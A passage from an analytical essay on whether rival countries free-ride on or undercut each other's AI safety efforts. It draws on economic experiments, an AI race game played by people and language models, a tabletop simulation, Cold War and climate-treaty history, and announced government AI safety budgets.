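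Frightening a rival is also politically difficult, because a government would have to convince the rival that the government's own AI was dangerous. Its citizens, allies and customers would hear the same message and could put pressure on it long before the rival did. The government could send the message privately, but the rival would then have more reason to suspect a bluff.

The tactic is also less attractive when both sides have the same amount to lose, and for a catastrophe that kills everyone the amounts are probably close. The countries might still differ in how likely they think the catastrophe is. A government that doubts the danger can carry on while a worried rival retreats, and so get the benefit of brinkmanship without intending it. By the definition used here this is carelessness, since that government would have skipped the safety work anyway. But the rival may not be able to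 tell carelessness from the deliberate tactic, so a government that understood the danger could gain by pretending to doubt it. Pretending to doubt the danger seems to be the most plausible form the tactic could take with AI, because the government doesn't have to announce that its systems are unsafe, although the rival does have to see the danger for itself.

Rendall and colleagues, by contrast, write that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence, and infer that every state has an incentive to share solutions to the alignment problem. They cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

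Rendall and colleagues assert this claim without modelling it, but it is hard to dispute as a statement about the catastrophe itself, since every country in the examples above would lose heavily if it happened. Brinkmanship is still possible because a country may want its rival to fear the catastrophe, and may accept a small chance of it in return. The United States wanted neither a nuclear war nor a Soviet accident, but, as Rendall and colleagues note, it risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

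Their inference about sharing is sound in ordinary conditions. Suppose a country would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe and has a safety finding that would remove one percentage point of risk from its rival's systems. Sharing the finding would reduce the country's expected loss by 10, so it would keep the finding back as a bargaining chip only if it expected to win concessions worth more than that. The overlap between safety and capabilities research is a more ordinary reason for secrecy.

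## Experiments with people and simulation games

In the models so far, each player works out its best response and acts on it. To check whether people behave this way, experimenters can pay them to play similar games. The closest tests of free-riding on protection from a shared catastrophe come from climate research.

### Paying to avoid a shared loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put players in groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into the group's common account. If the account reached €120, all players in the group kept what they had left. Otherwise they lost it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group.

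A player who pays a fair share of the target, €20, has €20 left. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 when the chance of loss is 90 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €36 when it is 10 per cent. Only the 90 per cent version gives the group a clear reason to pay. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study, repeated that version and found that only about half the groups reached the target. These failures came from a lack of trust, as in the stag hunt. A player who held back while the others paid their full shares would probably lose everything, so holding back made sense only for someone who expected the group to fall short anyway.

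Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, ran the 50 per cent version with 240 students in Magdeburg, Germany, but let a computer make the payments in the first three rounds. In the equal groups, it paid €2 a round for every player. In the unequal groups, it paid €4 a round for half the players and nothing for the others, so three players had €28 left when they took over and three had €40. Some groups could also make non-binding pledges, twice during the game, about how much they planned to pay. The table shows how many groups reached the target.

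| | Equal groups | Unequal groups |
|---|---|---|
| No pledges | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Pledges | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Pledges seem to help and inequality seems to hurt, but there were only ten groups of each kind. Even the largest effect of pledges, the rise from 2 to 6, is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.085 on a one-sided test).

In the unequal groups, rich players' early payments distinguished the groups that succeeded from those that failed. In the first round they controlled, rich players paid an average of €3.17 in groups that succeeded and €2.06 in groups that failed. Over the whole game, rich players in the failing groups paid €12.83 each and poor players €18.17. This is relevant to the tactic of refusing to pay so that another country will, because the rich players who held back did not get the poor ones to cover the shortfall, and the group missed its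 target. However, the tactic works best against a country with more to lose, and the poor players had less left to protect.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

In both experiments, the players knew the target. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when players don't know it, with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Each contributed chip earned €0.05 for every member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. The students first made non-binding proposals and pledges, then all contributed once at the same time.

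The threshold was 150 chips for half the groups. For the rest, it was between 100 and 200, chosen by spinning a wheel after the students had contributed. Some groups also faced an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20.

| What the group knew | Average total | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 77 | 0 of 10 |
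| Neither | 80 | 0 of 10 |

The incentives explain the collapse. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine students give 15 chips each. A student who also gives 15 pays €6 and prevents a loss of €15. Giving one chip fewer would save €1 but cause the whole loss, so nobody gains by cheating.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip after the hundredth cuts the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the student who contributes it. The student also gets the €0.05 that every chip earns, so a chip that costs €1 returns €0.20. The same chip is worth €2 to the group. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns the game from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which the students would all be better off if everyone bought the expensive chips, but each does better by leaving that to the others.

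The students were also more likely to keep their pledges when they knew the threshold. In that case 98 per cent gave at least as much as they had pledged, whereas about four in five gave less when they didn't know it. Pledges helped the students coordinate on an outcome that each already wanted, which may be why pledges also seemed to help in Tavoni and colleagues' game, where the target was known.

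### Which case AI resembles

AI looks more like the uncertain case, because nobody knows how much safety research would be enough or how slowly countries would have to develop AI. The contribution game has no threshold, since each unit of research lowers the risk a little. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that companies can sometimes keep to a safe pace, but the companies in its model know where the danger begins. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) finds that how risk falls as contributions rise can strongly affect whether cooperation is feasible.

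Countries could agree on a limit, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a system. They would then know where the limit was, but exceeding it slightly would not cause a catastrophe, so the limit alone would not remove the temptation to cheat. Barrett and Dannenberg make a similar point about climate talks. They think negotiators wanted science to set the threshold because a political choice would not have been credible.

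But the collapse was not inevitable. In the experiment, an expensive chip pays for itself when

X/w + 0.05 > 1

where X is the loss in euros and w is the width of the range in which the threshold might lie. With a loss of €15, the range would have to be narrower than about 16 chips. With a range of 100 chips, the loss would have to be more than €95. A government that greatly feared an AI catastrophe might therefore fund safety research without knowing how much is enough, because research is cheap compared with what it protects. Restraint may cost a country its place in the race, so the experiment's pessimistic result probably applies better to a pause than to a research budget.

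Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm in the experiment, but even the smallest possible loss, €10, was well above the €5.25 below which a student gains nothing by paying a full share. The result might suggest that countries can cooperate while disagreeing about how bad an AI catastrophe would be, but it may not apply to governments that doubt there is any danger. A student who thought there was only a one-in-three chance that the €15 loss was real would have valued avoiding it at €5 and kept the money.

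The students could lose only money that the experimenters had given them. A government has far more to lose, but it would also have to give up far more to cooperate, and it is hard to say which difference matters more. The contrast between 18 successes in 20 with a known threshold and none in 20 with an uncertain one is good evidence about incentives, but the success rates do not show how often governments would cooperate.

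Governments also act on behalf of others. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) brought the experimental design closer to this by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three. A player using an extortionate strategy pushes others to cooperate while keeping the larger share of the benefit. If national representatives tend to play this way, experiments with individuals may understate how hard countries would bargain over who pays.

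### An experiment on an AI race

None of these games has a prize for finishing first. In a July 2026 study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technology race.

In every round, each player chooses Safe, which moves them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moves them forward 1.5 steps. Players also earn points, shown here with the player's own first.

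| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is further ahead at the end wins 100 points. If the players tie, each gets 50. A winner, or a player who ties, may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by the maximum chance, which is 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version. In the 60 per cent version, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time has a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

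The setback harms only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can show how people respond to a rival's speed, but not how they respond to a danger the rival creates for them.

The rules also make Unsafe very attractive. Suppose two players choose Safe throughout a nine-round race in the 90 per cent version. They tie, and each gets 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once and the other doesn't respond, the one who chose Unsafe wins the whole prize but faces a 10 per cent chance of a setback, for an expected score of 99 points. A player who is sure to lose has no reason to choose Safe, because losers never suffer setbacks and Unsafe always earns 1.4 points more in the round.

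#### The planned tests

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5. Winning the race was worth £2. Before the race began, each participant chose one of six gambles as a measure of their appetite for risk.

The researchers registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both versions. The researchers also expected appetite for risk to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

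Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent version after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Participants in this version chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, and the difference from the other versions is only just statistically significant in the main sample (p = 0.049). The difference is also hard to interpret, because they ran this version later with a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of participants, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent version.

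#### The exploratory findings

The study's best-known claims come from unplanned analyses, so they need confirmation in a new experiment. The clearest is that people tended to copy their rival. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe.

The size of this effect is uncertain. In the model the researchers had planned to test appetite for risk with, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high for a player who had just chosen Safe, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). That model attributes lasting differences between pairs to the pair rather than to the rival's last move, so it may miss copying that began early and became a habit.

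If the finding holds, it is evidence against offsetting. A player who saw a rival's caution as a chance to pull ahead would choose Unsafe more often after the rival chose Safe, but these players chose it less often. Their choices were strategic complements, as in the stag hunt.

The evidence on race position is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was significant in only one of the two main analyses, and only barely (p = 0.048). Among players who had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the estimates suggest instead that those ahead were more likely to choose it again. The study therefore gives only slight support to the follower's gamble in Stafford and colleagues' model. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because under the rules a player who is certain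 to lose risks nothing by choosing Unsafe.

### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, again as companies. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. These averages don't show how varied the play was. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two.

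The models' choices also depended on details of the instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When the instructions described its company's executive as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last.

A model may also choose moves without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but could work out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better. Even so, simulations with language models are more useful for finding faults in an experiment's design than for predicting what people or governments would do.

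*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) comes closer to the decisions governments make. It compares the choices people and language models make for the United States in a crisis with China over Taiwan. The first-round options include cutting exports of semiconductor technology to China by 10 per cent, by 50 per cent or completely. Such cuts could slow a rival's AI development, but here they are moves in a military and economic crisis, and neither side chooses how fast to build AI or how much to spend on making it safe.

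### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which people play states and companies in an AI race. Two teams usually play the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects, and it can keep these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens. If a team builds an AI powerful enough to transform society, whether it is safe usually depends partly on a dice roll.

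Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, including students, think-tank staff and employees of AI companies. At least 39 games included people who worked in or were training for AI development or governance.

The facilitators report that companies almost always raced when research was public. Companies emphasized safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Teams that agreed to slow down often deceived one another. In one example, a company signed a treaty against advancing AI before the safety research was complete, then continued in secret. The facilitators came to think that companies and states were unlikely to contribute equally to safety in reality, but they still consider coordination on safety research critical.

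The games also support one of the doubts about frightening a rival into holding back. When companies in one country raced ahead and neglected safety, the other country sometimes attacked. More generally, the losing side often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

The simulation games provide much weaker evidence than the experiments. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the study. They wrote it partly from memory because they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They describe what happened "often" or "usually" but rarely give counts, and they ran no games with different rules for comparison. Players risked nothing, and many came from groups already worried about AI.

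Gruetzemacher and colleagues also designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early. Unsurprisingly, companies usually did. Secret cheating on agreements is somewhat better evidence, because the rules allowed it but players had to choose it. Even so, a player who breaks a treaty in an afternoon's game doesn't have to deal with the other side the following year.

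## The historical record: weapons, chemicals and climate

Governments in earlier rivalries faced real consequences when they held back, cheated or shared safety technology, so their conduct is a useful check on the models and games. But there are few such cases, and the documents that would explain a government's motives are often still secret.

None of the cases closely resembles AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the usual objections to the comparison, which are that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. Hatz replies that it is also useful to learn that a policy which worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. That is reasonable if one can identify why the policy worked.

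### Telling a rival how to lock its bombs

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code held by higher authority. The United States first wanted these locks for its own weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied bases. *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), a collection of White House papers, describes a crash programme to install them. The programme is dated two weeks after officials presented the options to President Kennedy.

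The United States then told its main enemy, the Soviet Union, about the locks. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described them in a speech at an arms-control conference in Michigan. Officials wanted the Soviets to fit their own locks, because a Soviet officer who launched a missile without orders could have killed millions of Americans.

McNaughton disclosed the idea of the locks and their purpose, but the United States kept the designs and codes secret. The United States lost little by sharing the idea, since it made Soviet weapons no more powerful. The Soviet Union later developed its own locks, though it is not clear that the American disclosure was the reason.

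The United States was less willing to share safety technology when it was harder to separate from the weapon. Engineers built later locks deep into the warhead, so explaining a lock could reveal how the warhead worked. When China asked for help with permissive action links in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, fearing that helping would give away too much about weapon design. According to Hatz, Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China similarly found that sharing complex safety technology takes close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

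This supports Rendall and colleagues' claim that rivals have reason to share safety methods, but only for methods that overlap little with capabilities, such as tests and shutdown mechanisms. Alignment methods may be more like the locks that China asked for, since using them might require a rival to know how the developer trains its systems.

### Biological weapons after the American renunciation

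In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme, and the country destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971. In April 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. After the convention came into force in 1975, the Soviet programme continued in breach of it and eventually had 40 to 50 facilities. The Federation of American Scientists calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind (*The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*).

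Nobody outside the Russian government can check whether the Soviet Union did more because the United States was doing less. Without that link, this is not a case of offsetting, however much it looks like a rival exploiting restraint. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to some point between 1969 and 1971 and notes that the official documents from the time are still secret.

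#### Reasons that had little to do with restraint

The Soviet programme dated from about 1928, so American restraint did not create it. Around 1970, genetic engineering began to offer a way to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war, and Soviet biology was well behind the West. Zilinskas argues that this led Soviet biologists to "play the military card", using the promise of new weapons to bring the techniques into Soviet laboratories. They would have had this motive even if Nixon had not renounced biological weapons.

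The earlier American programme also helped the Soviet one. Leitenberg finds that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed American work visible before 1969. He adds that the US Defense Department carelessly published technical details of its biological munitions, which the Soviet Union apparently copied.

#### Distrust and deception

Soviet officials may not have believed that the United States had stopped. Ken Alibek, who joined the programme in 1975 and became a senior manager, later wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement.

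American agencies had encouraged this disbelief. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to send messages claiming that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year, a few months before the Central Committee's decision. In *Polyakov's Run*, an article about the deception, Garthoff (2000) asks whether American intelligence was "a little too clever".

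Leitenberg considers the deception foolish but concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that it did not affect the decision. He adds that Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention it, and that Soviet intelligence never found a possible site for the supposed American programme. The documents are weak evidence, since the earliest dates from about 15 years after the decision. The interviews are stronger evidence, because officials who broke a treaty would have had an obvious reason to blame American deception, and apparently they did not.

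If Soviet leaders believed the messages, they were responding to American weapons that they thought existed. That is nearly the opposite of offsetting, and more honesty from the United States might have prevented it. If they knew that the United States had stopped, they may have seen an opportunity or gone ahead for their own reasons. The evidence best supports the explanation that they had their own reasons, but not strongly enough to rule out the other two.

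#### A treaty without inspections

The convention did little to stop cheating. Britain's original draft banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions. The Soviet Union then lied to hide its programme. In 1990, Alibek brought the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov, the official reply to an American and British protest. According to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, Karpov told Alibek he knew that "none of what is written here is true" (CISSM 2013).

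Western governments had long suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, especially after anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, but they had no detailed account until a defector gave them one in 1989. They then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister about the programme as many as 15 times in just over a year, without success.

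The United States could tolerate being wrong about Soviet compliance. Susan Wright, a historian of science, observes that Nixon's decision gave up the weapons with the least military use. Leitenberg notes that Soviet biological weapons could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. A country that paused AI development while a rival secretly continued could lose much more. Violations might be no easier to detect, because permitted and forbidden AI research can use the same computers, just as vaccine and weapons research can use the same laboratories.

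### The nuclear test moratorium

Nuclear tests are a better comparison in one respect, because both superpowers valued them highly. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union, which had just completed a series of tests, announced that it would stop if others did. The United States and Britain kept testing, and the Soviet Union started again in September. The United States had planned its 1958 tests before the Soviet announcement, so its testing was not offsetting.

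That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that it was possible to monitor a test ban. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend testing for a year once negotiations began. By early November, all three countries had stopped testing. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out 111 tests between them in 1958 and none in 1959 or 1960.

The three countries had no treaty and no inspectors, and they did not agree on exactly what counted as a test. In 1960 and 1961, the Los Alamos laboratory secretly conducted 35 experiments to check whether American warheads could explode by accident. Each had a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT. A Soviet observer who discovered these safety experiments could reasonably have suspected cheating. A pause in AI development that allowed safety research would raise a similar problem, since some safety experiments require training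 powerful systems.

The moratorium weakened before it ended. In December 1959, Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb two months later. The Soviet Union had promised not to test unless the Western powers did. It resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and conducted more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It must have prepared for these tests during the moratorium.

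Nikita Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists of the decision in July, during the Berlin crisis. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, argued in a note he passed to Khrushchev that new tests would mainly help the United States, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. In public, the Soviet government blamed Western threats and the French tests.

American restraint seems a poor explanation for the timing of the Soviet tests, since the Soviet Union had been able to exploit it for nearly three years. It did make the surprise more valuable to the Soviet Union, because the United States was less ready to test. Kennedy concluded in March 1962 that the United States should never again offer "an uninspected moratorium". A country could prepare a similar surprise during an AI pause by stockpiling chips and research ideas, then using them all at once.

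The two countries carried out 175 tests in 1962, well above the 1958 total. In 1963, they and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect violations from outside the other's territory. They continued testing underground, where detection was harder.

### Carbon leakage

Unlike the military cases, climate policy provides measurements of how much one country's restraint raises emissions elsewhere. Economists define the leakage rate as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. If a country cuts 100 tonnes and others emit 14 more as a result, the rate is 14 per cent, and at a rate of 100 per cent the cut would not reduce global emissions.

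Leakage can happen without any government changing its policy. Production moves abroad, and lower demand for coal and oil reduces their price, so other countries burn more. In Hoel's model, by contrast, governments cut emissions less because another country has cut more.

| Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Branger and Quirion (2014) | Review of model estimates | Leakage mostly between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14% |
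| Babiker (2005) | Model in which energy-intensive industry can relocate on a large scale | Leakage of up to 130% |
| Naegele and Zaklan (2019) | Trade data for European manufacturing | No evidence of leakage from the European Union's carbon market |
| Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) | Data on countries with and without Kyoto Protocol targets | Targets cut domestic emissions by about 7% but did not reduce the emissions caused by what countries consumed |

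When only some countries cut emissions, models usually predict that increases elsewhere offset less than half of the cut. In Babiker's extreme case, total emissions rise, but few other models produce results close to this.

The two studies of what happened afterwards seem to contradict each other. Naegele and Zaklan find no leakage, while Aichele and Felbermayr's result implies that imports replaced roughly everything that countries with targets had cut. Part of the difference is that the European carbon market gave few factories a strong reason to move in the years studied, because permits were cheap and many were free. Aichele and Felbermayr compare whole countries over a period in which China joined the World Trade Organization and its exports soared. They try to separate the effect of the targets from other influences, but this is difficult with such a large change in world trade.

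Neither study settles the question, because both look mainly at trade and would miss most of the effect of cheaper fuel. The policies they examine were also mild, which makes them weak evidence about severe ones. Still, the measurements make it hard to argue that rivals always cancel out restraint.

The AI equivalent would be customers, investors and researchers moving from a company or country that slows down to one that does not. This could happen faster than in heavy industry, since cement is expensive to ship and providing access to an AI model abroad costs almost nothing. The resulting danger is harder to predict. An extra tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, but extra money for an AI company may add a lot of risk if the company is a close rival and very little if it is far behind.

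### Factories paid to destroy a waste gas

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a gas used in refrigeration. The Kyoto Protocol counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under its credit schemes, a factory that destroyed the gas instead of releasing it could earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent avoided and sell them to buyers that needed to meet emissions limits.

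Suppose a factory produces 30 kilograms of the waste gas HFC-23 with each tonne of refrigerant. Destroying the gas earns 351 carbon credits, worth €3,510 if each sells for €10. Wara (2007), in *Is the global carbon market working?*, estimated that projects to destroy HFC-23 would earn €4.7 billion from credits, although destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant, so they could profit by making refrigerant that nobody needed or by running the plant to produce more HFC-23.

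The scheme for developing countries limited how much waste gas could earn credits, but did not remove the incentive to produce more of it. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) found that two plants produced less HFC-23 during periods when they could not claim credits for destroying it.

The clearest evidence comes from *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015), a study of every Russian project that earned Kyoto credits for destroying HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas. All of them raised their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn more credits by producing more waste. Higher demand for the factories' ordinary products is unlikely to explain the increases, because they followed the change in what could earn credits.

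The harm came from the credits, which allowed buyers to emit more carbon dioxide in exchange for cuts that were not real. The additional gas did little direct harm because the factories destroyed it.

The planned end of the payments offers a closer parallel to the theory of raising harm before negotiations. After the European Union decided to stop accepting HFC-23 credits from 2013, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that an official at China's fund for such projects had warned that factories would stop burning the gas if they lost the credits. Because they had been paid for this cheap safety measure, the factories could threaten to withdraw it.

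These factories wanted money, while a country that raised the risk from AI might want a rival to slow down. But an AI agreement could contain the same mistake. If one country paid another for each dangerous project it closed, the recipient would gain by starting projects just to close them. A payment based on the cost of the safety measure would be less tempting to exploit than one based on the value of the disaster avoided.

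### How the Montreal Protocol changed the incentives

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls.

Conditions for cooperation on the Montreal Protocol were unusually good. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States was therefore like the large contributor in the contribution game, who pays for a public good whatever others do. Chemical companies such as DuPont also expected to sell substitutes, and preferred international limits to American rules that would bind only them.

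Poorer countries had less to gain, and any country could have stayed out and made CFCs for export. The Montreal Protocol discouraged this by banning members from trading the controlled chemicals, and later some products containing them, with non-members.

The trade ban made joining more attractive as more countries joined. Suppose a country saves 3 by staying out and would lose 10 if it could trade with nobody. If countries with 20 per cent of the trade have joined, it loses 2 by staying out, so it stays out, but if they have 40 per cent, it loses 4, so it joins. Participation becomes a strategic complement, as in the stag hunt, and the remaining problem is getting enough countries to join at the start. To address this, the protocol was designed to come into force only once at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

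The ban also limited leakage, since a factory that moved to a non-member could not sell its CFCs back to members. Its contribution to the protocol's success is uncertain, because so many countries joined that members rarely had to use it.

Payments persuaded countries that might not have responded to the threat of lost trade. India and China objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990, the members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' additional costs of giving up the chemicals. It began with $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also had ten more years to comply.

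Unlike the HFC-23 credits, the fund covered costs such as converting a factory, so recipients had less incentive to increase production just to be paid to stop.

The Montreal Protocol's success depended heavily on substitutes for CFCs, which let countries keep their refrigerators. The most advanced AI might have no comparable substitute. Trade measures could still matter for AI because few companies can make the most advanced chips, but those measures would have to outweigh a much larger gain than countries got from CFCs.

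Cheating was also easier to catch. In 2018, scientists measuring the atmosphere reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had been rising since about 2012. Others traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. The scientists did not need permission to enter a factory because the gas had drifted to monitoring stations in other countries, whereas a secret AI training run would leave no such trace.

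## The record of AI so far: who funds safety, and how rivals answer restraint

The published budgets of government AI safety bodies are the most direct evidence on whether countries free-ride. The table gives sums that governments announced between 2022 and 2025. These sums are hard to compare because they cover different periods and kinds of work, and some may have changed since.

| Government | Announced funding |
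|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million a year for the AI Security Institute |
| United States | $10 million in 2024 for the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years for the Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| Singapore | S$50 million for the research centre that later became its AI Safety Institute |
| European Union | About €9 million for outside experts to help its AI Office assess dangerous models |

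Japan's safety institute is part of an existing government agency, and China's counterpart, formed in 2025, is a network of existing universities and laboratories. This makes it hard to tell how much either government spends on safety alone.

All these sums are small beside the money going into AI itself. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, an article on the calls for a slowdown, reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026. That is roughly 900 times the British institute's annual budget. Only part of the money will go into more capable models, but even a tenth of it would be about 90 times that budget.

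Company spending on safety is harder to measure, because outsiders have to rely on what companies choose to announce. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on superintelligence alignment. Fortune reported a year later that the team never received that much. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff into alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will follow, including leaders of its capabilities work. This is a real shift of effort, but some of it protects Anthropic's own secrets, which benefits other countries less than published alignment research does.

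Charities spend on a similar scale to governments. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research.

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, counted about 30,000 papers on AI safety published from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2 per cent of AI research. Its definition of safety is broad, so the share that deals with catastrophic risk must be smaller.

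### Telling free-riding from disbelief

A country can spend little on AI safety without free-riding. In the contribution game, a free-rider spends less when another country spends more, and would spend more if the other stopped. A government that doubts the danger, or doesn't care about it, spends little whatever others do. New evidence of danger should lead both the free-rider and the doubter to spend more, so we can't tell them apart by their response to it. The best evidence of free-riding would be a safety budget that fell because a foreign one had risen.

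No government appears to have cut its spending on AI safety research because another government was funding it, though one that did would be unlikely to say so. In at least one small case the opposite happened. When Britain set up a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025, Canada's AI safety institute joined as a partner.

The American figure does not fit free-riding well. The theory of alliances predicts that the member with the most to lose will pay more than its share, but relative to the size of each economy, the British institute's annual budget is about 70 times what the American institute received in 2024. The comparison is crude, because the United States also funds safety work through other agencies and can leave some of it to companies based there, so it could be free-riding on those companies rather than on Britain.

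The reasons American officials gave suggest a motive other than free-riding. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that too many rules could destroy the AI industry before it got going (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). He was worried about losing the benefits of AI, and did not argue that other countries already had safety covered.

A demonstration of danger did more to change the government's behaviour. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, this prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. If doubt about the danger was the main obstacle to public spending, more evidence may increase spending more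 than a cost-sharing scheme would.

### Who uses whose research

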